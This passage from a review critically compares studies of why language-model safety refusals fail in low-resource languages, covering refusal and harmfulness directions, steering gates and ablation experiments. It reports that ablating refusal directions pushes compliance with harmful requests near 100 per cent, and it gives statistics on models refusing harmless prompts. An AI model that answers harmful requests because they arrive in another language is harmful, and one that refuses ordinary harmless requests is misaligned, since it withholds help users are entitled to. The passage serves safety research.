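English gained the most in every model, as Wang and colleagues' account predicts. Verma and Bharadwaj also tried a harder test, in which each harmless sentence was a lightly edited version of a toxic one, often differing by only a word or two. In Llama-2, the toxic and harmless sentences remained separate in English but were not clearly separated in Hindi either before or after training.

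The rest of the table fits less well with the idea that low separation means weak recognition. Before training, most of the models separated toxic sentences better in Hindi than in English, though they probably did not understand toxicity better in Hindi. Training then lowered the Hindi score in four of the six models, although the drop in Llama-3.1 was tiny. One of the four is Llama Guard 3, a version of Llama-3.1 that Meta trained to classify harmful content and that supports Hindi. Chinese has the lowest score of the four languages in every trained model, including Qwen2.5, for which Chinese is one of the two dominant languages.

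One reason may be that the model prepares its next word in the final layer. Safety training has taught the model to respond differently to toxic and non-toxic English sentences, which could separate them there even if the model could distinguish them just as well beforehand. Part of the increase in English would then come from a change in how the model responds. The material also differs from that of the refusal studies, because a toxic sentence is usually an insult, which gives the model no request to refuse. The results do not cover low-resource languages either. Verma and Bharadwaj describe Hindi, Chinese and German as medium-resource, and many other studies would put Chinese and German in the highest tier.

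### Training models to widen the separation

A stronger test is to increase the separation between harmful and harmless prompts and see whether the failures stop. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), did this with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. It first measured how far harmful prompts lie from what it calls a manifold, the region of the activation space that harmless prompts occupy. This distance, or margin, is significantly smaller in low-resource languages than in English. The difference, called the "spatial margin gap", correlates strongly with the rate at which harmful requests succeed.

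The correlation by itself could have a simpler cause. Models probably have less precise representations of every kind for a language with little text on the web, and that language also appears less often in safety training. The margin and the refusal rate would then both vary with the amount of data, even if the margin had no effect on refusal.

The training method, called SMO, addresses this more directly by using the gap as its training signal. For each prompt, the signal depends on how far the margin falls short in the target language. The method treats English as the standard to match and aims to leave performance in English unchanged. After training, attack success in low-resource languages fell to nearly zero, and often to exactly zero, while general performance across languages remained strong. This makes it less likely that the models had simply stopped answering in those languages.

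This is the best evidence that widening the separation can fix the problem, but it does not establish that poor recognition was the original fault. Harm and refusal coincide in English, so training that makes Swahili prompts resemble their English counterparts will probably strengthen the refusal signal along with any representation of harm. The same training could therefore help a model that already recognised the harm but did not refuse.

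An earlier method, *MPO*, has a similar design to SMO, with English as the reference, but it trains on how strongly the model favours a safe answer over an unsafe one (the "reward gap") rather than on the position of the prompts. Training with MPO nevertheless made safe and unsafe responses in Swahili more distinct in the model's internal representations. Greater separation can therefore result from learning to behave safely as well as cause it, although the MPO result concerns responses, not prompts.

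*Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) proposes a method that does not require retraining. It calculates a transformation that maps the features of harmful requests in low-resource languages onto the activation patterns that high-resource languages produce when the model behaves safely. A constraint derived from harmless data limits the side effects on ordinary requests. The approach fits the view that the model already has a usable safety mechanism in high-resource languages. But the target pattern includes both the recognition of harm and the preparation of a refusal, so we could not tell from the method's success which of the two had been missing.

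### Whether weak separation explains the failures

If insufficient separation causes the failures, languages with lower separation should fail more often. Among the non-English languages in Wang and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B, this pattern is almost entirely reversed, with lower silhouette scores generally accompanying fewer failures.

| Language | Silhouette score | Compliance rate (%) |
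|---|---|---|
| English | 0.50 | 1.9 |
| Yoruba | 0.32 | 82.9 |
| Korean | 0.25 | 29.2 |
| Thai | 0.24 | 10.0 |
| Chinese | 0.23 | 11.9 |
| German | 0.22 | 3.5 |

German has the lowest score but the fewest failures outside English, while Yoruba has the highest score but by far the most failures. Qwen has the same mismatch for Yoruba, with the second-highest score of the eight languages and the highest compliance rate. Only Gemma fits the prediction reasonably well, with English at the top and Yoruba at the bottom.

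Wang and colleagues noticed the problem and explain that harmful Yoruba prompts form a compact cluster that is still poorly separated from the harmless ones. This could be right, because two tight clusters can have high silhouette scores even when they are close together. An absolute distance, such as the margin in the ICML paper, might then be a better guide to failures. But in that case, Wang and colleagues are wrong to treat the silhouette scores as numerical confirmation of weak separation. Another problem is that the harmless prompts all come from Alpaca and differ from the harmful ones in topic and wording. Balani and Panda set out to expose this weakness of easy negatives.

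The evidence for parallel directions has a flaw of its own. Before computing a direction in any language, Wang and colleagues discarded the harmful prompts that the model was unlikely to refuse. They decided this with a refusal score, which compares the probability that the reply begins with a typical refusal word with the probability that it begins with anything else:

refusal score = log P(refusal word) − log P(any other word)

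The filter dropped prompts with a negative score, meaning those for which a refusal word is less likely than not. This makes sense for finding a direction that controls refusal, but it also means that the Yoruba direction for Llama comes from the kind of request Llama tends to refuse, and Llama refused only 17 per cent of the Yoruba test prompts. The high cosine similarity suggests that when Llama refuses in Yoruba, it uses the shared direction. It is much weaker evidence about the requests Llama answered, which are the ones the theory needs to explain.

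The list of refusal words adds to this doubt. For each model and language, the researchers chose the words that most often opened replies to harmful prompts but not to harmless ones. In German it was "Ich", and for Qwen in Yoruba it was "Mo", which means "I". For Llama in Yoruba it was "I", the same token as in English, so Llama may have written many of its Yoruba refusals in English. If so, the prompts that passed the filter were often ones that had already led the model to reply in English, and it would not be surprising if their direction resembled the English one.

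A more basic objection is that Wang and colleagues measured separation at the layer from which they had extracted the refusal direction, which they chose for its effect on refusal. They cite evidence that models encode harmfulness and refusal differently, and describe their own analysis as "downstream" of the step at which the model identifies harm. The model could therefore recognise harm clearly at an earlier layer and lose that signal before it affects refusal, which would also produce poor separation at the layer they measured.

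*Minionese* partly supports both possibilities. Separation between harmful and harmless prompts declined from the highest resource tier to the lowest in all three models it examined, as Wang and colleagues would expect. But it classified most of the failures as mixed, meaning the model represented the harm but the refusal signal still fell short of the threshold. Failures at the earlier stage, where the model does not detect the harm, were few and occurred only in the lowest tier. Aziz and colleagues go further and call the explanation from weak separation "incomplete", because they found that harmful and harmless prompts can be substantially separated in lower-resource languages without leading to refusal.

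## The view that models recognise the harm but do not act on it

A model can recognise harm without acting on it only if recognition and refusal depend on different signals. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found evidence of two such signals in Llama and Qwen chat models. They did not compare languages, but Aziz and colleagues have since argued that in many low-resource language failures, the model recognises the harm but does not refuse. On their account, the activations still distinguish a harmful Burmese request from a harmless one, but the harmful request scores too low to trigger a refusal.

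### Separate signals for harm and refusal

Zhao and colleagues compared activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the template tokens. The model has processed the entire request by both points, but they had noticed that refusals depend heavily on the template tokens, which suggested that the model prepares its refusal there.

The researchers compared the model's activations on requests it had handled wrongly with its activations on two reference groups, harmful requests it had refused and harmless requests it had answered. At the end of the request, wrongly answered harmful requests were closer to the harmful group, and wrongly refused harmless requests were closer to the harmless group. At the end of the prompt, the mistakes were instead closer to the group that had received the same kind of reply. The activations therefore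 seem to reflect harm at the end of the request and the coming reply at the end of the prompt.

Zhao and colleagues point out that the model may instead have misjudged these requests, in which case the end of the prompt would still encode harm, but incorrectly. To test this, they computed a difference-in-means direction at each position and steered with it. Both directions made models refuse harmless requests, so the researchers could not tell them apart by refusals alone. They therefore added a question to each request, asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. The table shows the typical answers.

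| Request | Change to the activations | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | None | No |
| Harmless | Add the harmfulness direction | Certainly |
| Harmless | Add the refusal direction | No |
| Harmful | None | Certainly |
| Harmful | Subtract the harmfulness direction | No |
| Harmful | Add the refusal direction | No |

Adding the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer about a request to make a cake from "No" to "Certainly", as if the request were dangerous. Adding the refusal direction usually left the answer at "No". Zhao and colleagues conclude that the refusal direction tends to leave the model's judgement of harm unchanged, but their test cannot establish this, because the refusal direction itself promotes words like "No". When a reader on the forum LessWrong asked whether answering "No" really counts as refusing, Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction may work in a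 shallow way, by eliciting words that mean refusal. The test is more convincing about the harmfulness direction, because "Certainly" is the opposite of a refusal word.

The two directions are also nearly orthogonal in Llama 2, where Zhao and colleagues report a cosine of only about 0.1 between them. When they fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, the harmfulness signal barely changed, so a model can still represent harm after it stops refusing. An action failure is therefore possible in principle, but this experiment doesn't show whether it happens in Burmese or Amharic. The fine-tuned models lost a refusal they once had, whereas a model may never have learned to refuse in those languages.

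### Refusals and harm scores in 23 languages

Aziz and colleagues extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages by using Google Translate to translate its prompts into nine more. These nine include every low-resource language in the study except Yoruba. Each language has 572 harmful and 500 harmless test prompts. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini judged whether each reply was a refusal.

| Model | Harmful refused, high-resource (%) | Harmful refused, middle (%) | Harmful refused, low (%) | Harmless refused, high-resource (%) | Harmless refused, low (%) |
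|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6 | 74.4 | 28.8 | 0.9 | 13.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5 | 92.5 | 70.3 | 1.7 | 10.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5 | 69.8 | 32.5 | 0.6 | 5.9 |
| Average | 87.9 | 78.9 | 43.9 | 1.1 | 9.8 |

Poor translation probably explains little of the drop. When the harmful prompts were translated back into English, those from low-resource languages scored 88 to 94 out of 100 for similarity to the originals, compared with 93 to 96 for those from high-resource languages.

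The choice of judge matters more, at least in the middle tier. Llama refused 50.5 per cent of harmful Korean prompts according to GPT-4o-mini, but about 96 per cent according to PolyGuard, a multilingual safety classifier. For Japanese, which is in the high tier, the figures were 57 and 95 per cent. Much of Llama's apparent weakness in these two languages may come from the judge. PolyGuard does not cover the six low-resource languages, but another classifier, Qwen3Guard, covers four of them. Using it instead of GPT-4o-mini changed each model's average refusal rate for harmful prompts in those four languages by less than 4 points, so the low-resource gap does not depend on GPT-4o-mini.

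Aziz and colleagues looked for harm in the activations by pooling the ten high-resource languages and computing one harmfulness direction per layer. They ablated the direction at each layer and kept the layer where this stopped the most refusals, which was layer 15 in Qwen, 20 in Gemma and 10 in Llama. Ablation there reduced the refusal rate for harmful requests in the high-resource languages to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15 per cent in Gemma and Llama. In Qwen and Gemma, the pooled direction had a larger effect than a direction computed from English alone.

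They then used the same direction to score prompts in the other 13 languages. If the models did not encode harm in Khmer, or encoded it in an unrelated way, harmful and harmless Khmer prompts would get similar scores and the AUROC would be close to 0.5. The AUROC was above 0.85 in most languages and far above chance in all of them. Some of the high values came from languages in which the model refused fewer than a quarter of harmful requests.

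In all three models, however, harmful prompts scored lower on average in the low-resource tier. Aziz and colleagues propose that this is why refusal fails, since the model refuses when the score is high enough and harmful low-resource prompts often do not reach that level. To test this, they added increasing amounts of the direction to the activations. Refusals in the low-resource languages recovered, but they peaked at a larger addition than in the high-resource languages.

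### How a model can separate prompts well and refuse few of them

An invented example shows how a high AUROC can occur alongside a low refusal rate. Suppose harmfulness scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in every group, and the model refuses any prompt scoring above 3. In English, harmful prompts average 6 and harmless ones 0, so the model refuses nearly every harmful prompt and almost no harmless ones. In a low-resource language, harmful prompts average 2 and harmless ones −2.

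Write Φ(z) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The difference between two randomly drawn scores has a standard deviation of √2, so

AUROC = Φ((mean harmful − mean harmless) / √2) = Φ(4 / 1.41) = 0.998

The share of harmful prompts that the model refuses depends instead on the distance from their mean to the threshold:

harmful refusal rate = Φ(mean harmful − threshold) = Φ(2 − 3) = 0.16

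The model refuses only 16 per cent of harmful prompts, although its scores rank them above harmless prompts almost perfectly. Lowering the refusal threshold from 3 to 0, or adding 3 to every score, would make it refuse 98 per cent of harmful prompts and only 2 per cent of harmless ones.

The model would also refuse 16 per cent of harmful prompts if they still averaged 2 but harmless ones averaged 1. In that case, though, no threshold would separate the two groups well.

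| Invented case | Mean score, harmful | Mean score, harmless | AUROC | Harmful refused at threshold 3 (%) | Best threshold | Harmful refused there (%) | Harmless refused there (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6 | 0 | 1.00 | 99.9 | 3 | 99.9 | 0.1 |
| Low-resource, scores shifted | 2 | −2 | 0.998 | 16 | 0 | 98 | 2 |
| Low-resource, scores squeezed together | 2 | 1 | 0.76 | 16 | 1.5 | 69 | 31 |

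Aziz and colleagues' explanation resembles the shifted case, and Wang and colleagues' resembles the squeezed one. The real results seem to fall between the two. An AUROC of 0.85 is well above chance, but under the same assumptions the averages are only about 1.5 standard deviations apart. The best threshold would then refuse 77 per cent of harmful prompts and 23 per cent of harmless ones, so even a perfectly calibrated model would make many mistakes.

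A lower average score for harmful prompts does not establish a shift either. If the average for harmless prompts falls by the same amount, the scores have shifted, but if it stays the same, the gap between the two averages has narrowed. Aziz and colleagues emphasise the fall in scores for harmful prompts, and they allow in their conclusion that scores may "weaken or shift". The larger additions needed for refusal also fit both cases, because that test measured refusals of harmful prompts but not of harmless ones.

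### A gate that recalibrates refusal

A more informative test is whether information already in the activations can make the model refuse harmful prompts without refusing harmless ones as well. Aziz and colleagues built what they call a few-shot latent gate for this purpose. It classifies each prompt and then steers the model accordingly, without changing its weights:

1. Compute a harmfulness direction for each of the ten high-resource languages.
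2. Use these ten directions as axes, so that ten numbers describe each prompt instead of several thousand.
3. Fit a logistic regression that classifies prompts as harmful or harmless from the ten numbers. The training data are 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts from each high-resource language, plus 32 of each from the target language.
4. Choose the threshold that gives the best F1 score on training examples. F1 balances the share of harmful prompts caught against the share of alarms that are correct.
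5. For each new prompt, add the pooled harmfulness direction if the classifier's score is above the threshold, and ablate it otherwise.

The size of the addition also comes from the high-resource languages, as the distance from the lower quartile of their harmless scores to the upper quartile of their harmful scores. In the invented example this would be about 7.3, which would move the average harmful low-resource prompt from 2 to 9.3, far above the refusal threshold of 3. The model would then refuse almost every prompt that the classifier caught.

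Aziz and colleagues tested the gate in the six low-resource languages and measured its effect on refusal selectivity.

| Model | Unmodified | Gate, high-resource examples only | Gate with 32 + 32 target-language examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |
| Average | 34.0 | 44.4 | 54.5 |

The full gate raised average refusals of harmful prompts from 43.9 to 67.2 per cent, while refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 9.9 to 12.7 per cent. One of the clearest successes was Gemma in Burmese, where refusals rose from 54.9 to 85.1 per cent for harmful prompts and by only 2 points, to 5.8 per cent, for harmless ones. Gemma must therefore have encoded a distinction between harmful and harmless Burmese prompts that it was not fully using.

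Aziz and colleagues compare the gate's average of 54.5 with two earlier steering methods, CAST and AdaSteer, which scored 33.6 and 6.8 when adapted to the same training data. This comparison makes the gate look better than it is. The unmodified models averaged 34.0, so adapted CAST gave no overall improvement and adapted AdaSteer lowered the average by about 27 points. AdaSteer averaged about 29 with its original training data, so the adaptation seems to have harmed it. The gate's gain of about 20 points over the unmodified models is a fairer measure of its effect.

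Llama refused harmful prompts less often when the gate had examples only from high-resource languages. In Khmer, for instance, its refusal rate fell from 44.8 to 25.3 per cent. The gate ablates the direction from every prompt it classifies as harmless, so when it misses a harmful prompt, it can remove a refusal the model would otherwise have given. Giving the gate examples from the target language corrected most of this.

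Calibration in one low-resource language often helped in others. When Aziz and colleagues added one such language to Gemma's classifier, the average F1 was 0.912 on that language and 0.908 on the other five. The corresponding averages were 0.843 and 0.792 for Qwen, and 0.804 and 0.628 for Llama. Gemma's scores seem to change in much the same way in all six languages, which would be expected if it represents harm in a shared form, but Llama's do so much less.

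With only one or two labelled examples per class, setting a new threshold on the shared high-resource direction usually classified prompts better than estimating a new direction from the same examples. This would be surprising if each low-resource language had its own unrelated representation of harm.

The gate takes much less computing than retraining a model to widen the separation, and it adds only about 1 to 2 per cent to the time a model takes to write a reply. Aziz and colleagues also report that it does not reduce general ability, since scores on Global-MMLU, a multilingual test of knowledge, hardly changed. But Qwen and Gemma scored between 23 and 29 per cent before steering, and guessing would score 25 per cent because the questions have four options, so the test could not have detected much damage.

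### The failures that remain after steering

Even with the gate, about a third of harmful prompts did not get a refusal. Aziz and colleagues divided these failures into two groups. In a classifier error, the gate classifies a harmful prompt as harmless. In a post-intervention non-refusal, the gate classifies the prompt as harmful and adds the direction, but the model does not refuse. The table gives each group as a share of all harmful prompts in the six languages.

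| Model | Refused (%) | Classifier error (%) | Post-intervention non-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.6 | 12.0 | 25.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 90.8 | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0 | 25.9 | 26.2 |

Classifier errors made up 94 per cent of the remaining failures in Gemma, 50 per cent in Llama and 32 per cent in Qwen. Aziz and colleagues write that threshold calibration would address most of Gemma's. This seems optimistic, because the gate's threshold had already been set with the help of 64 examples from the target language. A lower threshold would catch more harmful prompts but also more harmless ones. Some of Gemma's errors probably come from prompts whose harm it does not represent clearly, which would make them recognition failures.

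Qwen's failures look more like failures to act on recognised harm, but miscalibration cannot explain most of them. In Amharic, the classifier identified 83.6 per cent of harmful prompts, yet the model refused only 32 per cent even after steering. If low harmfulness scores were the only problem, such a large addition should have produced refusals, so something must also be going wrong between the score and the reply. Qwen may be unable to write a coherent refusal in Amharic, or a coherent answer of any kind. Under the judge's instructions, a garbled or irrelevant reply counts as a non-refusal unless it clearly declines, so some of these cases may be nonsense rather than harmful help.

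The result was similar on IndoSafety, a benchmark of harmful requests that native speakers wrote or edited in formal and colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. Some of the requests concern local religious and political tensions. Without steering, Qwen refused 6.0 per cent of the requests, Gemma 14.9 per cent and Llama 16.2 per cent. With gated steering, the rates rose to 68.1, 88.7 and 60.4 per cent. The classifier missed only about 5 per cent of the prompts, so most of Qwen's and Llama's remaining failures were on prompts it had flagged as harmful. Even with steering, Qwen failed to refuse 39 per cent of the requests about local tensions, and Llama 50 per cent.

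These results show that the gate can detect harm from the models' activations, which is not quite the same as the models recognising it. The gate is a separate classifier that researchers fitted to thousands of labelled prompts, and it may rely on information that has no effect on whether the unmodified model refuses. The steering results are better evidence because they show that the direction affects the model's replies, but the gate still determines which prompts have the direction added.

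### Refusals of harmless prompts

Models refuse more harmless prompts in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. Qwen's refusal rate for these prompts rises from 0.9 per cent in the high-resource languages to 13.5 per cent in the low-resource ones, and the other two models show a smaller rise. A downward shift in scores alone cannot explain this, because it would reduce refusals of harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. Either the scores also become more spread out, or the models sometimes decline for reasons unrelated to harm, such as not understanding the request.

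Unmodified Qwen's refusals in Yoruba and Amharic had almost nothing to do with harm. In Yoruba it refused 43.5 per cent of harmful prompts and 39.8 per cent of harmless ones, a selectivity of 3.7 points. In Amharic it refused 4.4 per cent of harmful prompts and 5.4 per cent of harmless ones, so its selectivity was slightly negative. Aziz and colleagues describe the failure as selective: models answer harmful requests while still answering harmless ones normally. That description fits Llama in Swahili much better than Qwen in Yoruba. Llama refused 38.6 per cent of harmful Swahili prompts and 0.8 per cent of harmless ones.

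The gate raised Qwen's selectivity to 38.6 points in Yoruba and 21.8 in Amharic. So the activations contained some information about harm that the unmodified model was not using, which supports Aziz and colleagues. But Qwen still refused nearly half of the harmless Yoruba prompts, and adjusting the refusal threshold alone would not make it reliably refuse harmful prompts and answer harmless ones.

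The choice of judge also makes these results less certain. In Swahili, Burmese, Khmer and Sinhala, Qwen3Guard labelled 12 points more of Qwen's replies to harmless requests as refusals than GPT-4o-mini did, but almost the same share of its replies to harmful requests. By Qwen3Guard's labels, Qwen's average selectivity in these languages would be about 11 points instead of 22. Aziz and colleagues checked GPT-4o-mini against human labels on 600 replies and found 92.5 per cent agreement. In 32 of the 45 disagreements, GPT-4o-mini had counted a refusal where the human had not.

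### Whether the score measures harm or refusal

Aziz and colleagues computed what they call a harmfulness direction at the final token of the prompt. Zhao and colleagues found that activations there reflect the coming reply more than the harm of the request, so by their definition the direction would be a refusal direction. They would have looked for harm a few tokens earlier, at the end of the request.

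The choice of layer also matters. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found separate harmfulness and refusal directions in five model families. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions are most similar around layer 12 and diverge most in layers 20 to 28. Aziz and colleagues used layer 10 for Llama, close to where the directions are most similar, so their Llama score probably mixes harmfulness and refusal.

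If so, the low-resource results could also mean that a harmful Khmer prompt produces a partial refusal signal, stronger than that of most harmless prompts but too weak to cause a refusal. Wang and colleagues' theory predicts much the same. *Minionese* similarly describes the refusal mechanism in its own results as "intact but untriggered". A weak refusal signal could result from weak recognition or from a weak link between recognition and refusal, and a score that mixes recognition with refusal cannot show which.

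Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, avoided this problem by measuring harm and refusal separately. They studied Sarvam-30B, an open model for English and the major Indic languages that writes out its reasoning before answering. They used 100 harmful requests, each paired with a closely matched harmless one, in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. They computed the harm direction from the prompts. They computed the refusal direction by comparing activations from replies that refused with those from replies that complied, at the point where the verdict appears.

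At layer 11 of 19, the harm directions for the Indic languages had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 with the English direction, so the model represents harm in nearly the same way in all six languages. The refusal direction was almost at right angles to the harm direction at every layer. Most of the change that accompanies a refusal came in the last few layers, well after harm became detectable.

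Kompella and Mahajan then took harmful Indic requests that the model had answered and added the harm direction at layer 10 as it generated each token. The model refused 65 per cent of them, compared with 4 per cent of harmless requests given the same treatment. Adding a random direction of equal size made it refuse about 13 per cent of the harmful requests. Since the harmful and harmless requests received identical additions, and no outside classifier chose between them, the model itself must have distinguished them. This result is therefore stronger evidence than the gate that the model recognises harm without acting on it. The sample was small, however, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 65 per cent refusal rate runs from 50 to 78 per cent.

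They also found that part of the model suppressed refusals. When they halved the output of the attention step in the last layer, the model refused 54 per cent of the harmful requests it had previously answered, and only 1 in 35 harmless ones. The change made the model only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Amplifying the components that promote refusal was far less successful and mostly produced degraded text.

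Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the safety gap "is not a detection failure", but their measurements show that recognition was somewhat weaker outside English, as Wang and colleagues would expect. The averages for harmful and harmless prompts were 1.5 to 1.7 times as far apart in English as in the Indic languages, and a probe was about 7 percentage points more accurate in English. Recognition was still strong enough for the model to have refused many more prompts than it did. Sarvam-30B's results may not extend to a general-purpose model answering in Amharic, because its developers built it for Indic languages and it does most of its reasoning about Indic prompts in English.

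### How Aziz and colleagues revised their claim

In the abstract of their paper's first version (May 2026), Aziz and colleagues wrote that the high-resource direction separates low-resource prompts "nearly as well as high-resource ones". They concluded that "the relevant representation is present" and that only the calibration of the refusal decision fails to transfer.

Aziz and colleagues are more cautious in the revised abstract. They no longer compare the separation between harmful and harmless prompts with that in high-resource languages, and they conclude only that a "complete absence of harmfulness information" cannot explain many of the failures. In the paper, they add that some settings where the two kinds of prompt are poorly separated may need new representation learning. They still call the failures action failures in the title, and still argue that the gap reflects unused representations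 more than missing ones.

The evidence supports the revised claim well. An AUROC far above 0.5 and a gate that makes refusals more selective each show that some information survives. But hardly anyone claims that none does. Wang and colleagues argued that harmful and harmless prompts are closer together in some languages, not that they are indistinguishable. The remaining disagreement is about how much information survives, which the gate cannot settle. As Balani and Panda point out in reply, resetting a threshold can restore refusals even from a weak residual signal, and the harmless prompts in PolyRefuse are easy to tell from the harmful ones by their wording.

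## The view that the shared representation does not reach the least-resourced languages

Wang et al. and Aziz et al. disagree about why refusal fails, but both assume that low-resource languages share at least part of the English representation. Three studies from 2026 question this assumption. They suggest that the less training data a language has, the less of the representation it shares, with almost none shared by the languages that have the least data.

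When transfer from English fails, as it does for Tajik, the model may not recognise that a request is harmful, or it may encode the harm along a separate direction that is not connected to the English refusal mechanism.

### How much of the English direction remains in four African languages

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) tested Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. The researchers used Google Translate to translate Do-Not-Answer, a set of English questions that models should decline, and native speakers corrected the translations. The speakers then rewrote the questions to suit local idiom and circumstances while keeping the harmful intent. The resulting dataset, LoDNA, has a literal and a localised version of each question, so researchers can separate cultural difficulties from linguistic ones.

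For English and for each African language, the researchers computed the difference in means between the harmful questions and harmless text, at the final token in layer 16 of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Let r_en be the English difference and r_L the difference in language L. The "retained component" is the percentage of the English difference that r_L reproduces:

retained component = 100 × (r_en · r_L) / (r_en · r_en)

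The percentage retained is 100 if the two vectors are identical, zero if they are perpendicular, and negative if r_L points partly the opposite way. In the invented model with two numbers per token, the English difference is (3, 4) and the Yoruba difference is (1.5, 0.5), so Yoruba retains 6.5 / 25, or 26 per cent.

The table gives the retained component in per cent, for literal and then localised questions.

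| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | 5.8 / 4.9 | 8.6 / 6.6 | 3.7 / 2.4 |
| Hausa | −1.6 / −3.7 | 1.0 / −2.2 | −0.6 / −2.9 |
| Amharic | −7.4 / −7.6 | −1.2 / 0.5 | 2.1 / 1.9 |
| Swahili | 27.3 / 27.7 | −1.1 / −2.3 | −7.4 / −7.7 |

Apart from Swahili in Llama, every value is below 10 per cent and more than half are negative. The retained component equals the cosine between the two vectors multiplied by the ratio of their lengths, and the low values here come mainly from the cosine. The literal African vectors are 28 to 60 per cent as long as the English ones, and would have retained that much if they had pointed in the same direction. But their cosines with English lie between −0.15 and 0.14, except for Swahili in Llama, where the cosine is 0.46.

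Oppong and colleagues conclude that these models have no universal representation of harm that covers all four languages. Localising the questions made little difference, since the cosines between the literal and localised vectors were 0.95 to 0.996. The researchers suggest that the models encode the harmful concepts in each language but do not connect them to the English safety mechanism.

The choice of harmless text makes this hard to establish. The English text came from a safety dataset, the Twi text from a collection of parallel English and Twi text, and the text in the other languages from two datasets of everyday instructions. Each difference vector therefore combines harm with any other differences between the questions and the harmless text, such as topic or format. Suppose that a model represents harm identically in English and Hausa, as a vector h, and that these other differences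 add a vector a in English and b in Hausa. If a and b are each twice as long as h, and all three are perpendicular, the cosine between h + a and h + b is only 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2. The high cosines between literal and localised questions have the same weakness. Both vectors are measured from the same harmless average, so they would be similar even if the model represented no harm in either.

The results for Twi suggest that the measure picks up something other than harm. Twi has the highest retained component in Qwen and Mistral, and the second highest in Llama. Yet Qwen understood Twi so poorly that it answered one question in French, saying the question seemed to be written in Wolof.

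The Swahili result for Llama is harder to dismiss. Llama retained 27 per cent of the English vector in Swahili and none in Hausa, although the harmless texts in both languages came from the same dataset. Native speakers who read the replies also judged Llama's refusals to be better in Swahili than in the other African languages.

A language in which the models refuse reliably would have been a useful control. Oppong and colleagues write that no moderately resourced, safety-aligned language exists for models of this size. But in Wang and colleagues' tests, Llama refused 90 per cent of harmful requests in Thai. If Thai also retained less than 10 per cent of the component, low retention could not explain why refusal fails.

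The link to behaviour is also weak. Automatic judges are unreliable in these languages, so the researchers calculated the probability that a model would produce one of a list of standard refusals. This probability averaged about 1 per cent. It was nearly 4 per cent in Hausa and near 0.2 per cent in each of the other languages, although Hausa never retained more than 1 per cent of the English vector.

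The sample replies do not show whether the models recognised the harm. In the main text, Oppong and colleagues discuss a Swahili reply in which Mistral agreed to help find a buyer for stolen goods. They present it as a clear case of a model that understood a request and failed only to refuse it. But in their note beside the example, they write that Mistral did not understand the literal version and had a limited understanding of the localised one. They describe their geometric results as "correlational evidence rather than causal proofs" and recommend experiments that change the activations.

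### Refusal directions from Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Ivanova did intervene on the activations. She translated PolyRefuse into Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and repeated Wang and colleagues' procedure on Qwen2.5-14B, removing a refusal direction extracted from one language and measuring compliance in all four languages. The table gives compliance rates in per cent.

| Direction removed | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
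|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 24.7 | 87.9 | 92.0 |
| English | 99.8 | 99.8 | 97.7 | 99.1 |
| Belarusian | 93.2 | 95.5 | 89.5 | 96.5 |
| Bashkir | 5.9 | 43.9 | 72.2 | 84.6 |
| Tajik | 33.2 | 71.9 | 88.6 | 92.0 |

The model already answered most Bashkir and Tajik requests, so compliance in those languages could not rise much. Ivanova therefore calculated the share of the remaining refusals that each intervention eliminated:

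Δ = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

For the English direction, this is (0.977 − 0.879) / (1 − 0.879) = 0.81 in Bashkir and 0.89 in Tajik. So Qwen seldom refused in these languages, but when it did, the refusal usually depended on the English direction. The Belarusian direction transferred well to English (0.93) and moderately to Tajik (0.56), but hardly at all to Bashkir (0.13).

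The Bashkir and Tajik directions had much less effect. Removing the Tajik direction left compliance in Tajik unchanged, and removing the Bashkir direction lowered compliance in Bashkir (Δ = −1.30). Ivanova concludes that neither direction reliably changes refusal in any language, and that a direction works across languages only if it comes from a language in which the model is at least partly aligned.

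That conclusion is too strong for the Tajik direction. Removing it raised compliance from 4.9 to 33.2 per cent in English (Δ = 0.30) and from 24.7 to 71.9 per cent in Belarusian (Δ = 0.63). Sampling error cannot explain the English increase, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for compliance after removal is 29.6 to 37.2 per cent, well above 4.9. A comparison with random directions would help show whether the Tajik direction specifically affects refusal. The Δ of zero for Tajik requests is imprecise, because the model already complied with 92 per cent of them. The confidence interval for compliance corresponds to a Δ from −0.26 to 0.26.

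Poor transfer from Bashkir or Tajik would not establish that Qwen fails to recognise harm in these languages. If Qwen recognises the harm in Tajik requests but rarely refuses them, the difference between its activations on harmful and harmless Tajik prompts will mostly represent harmfulness and include very little refusal. Removing that difference might then leave refusals intact, as it would if Qwen had not recognised the harm.

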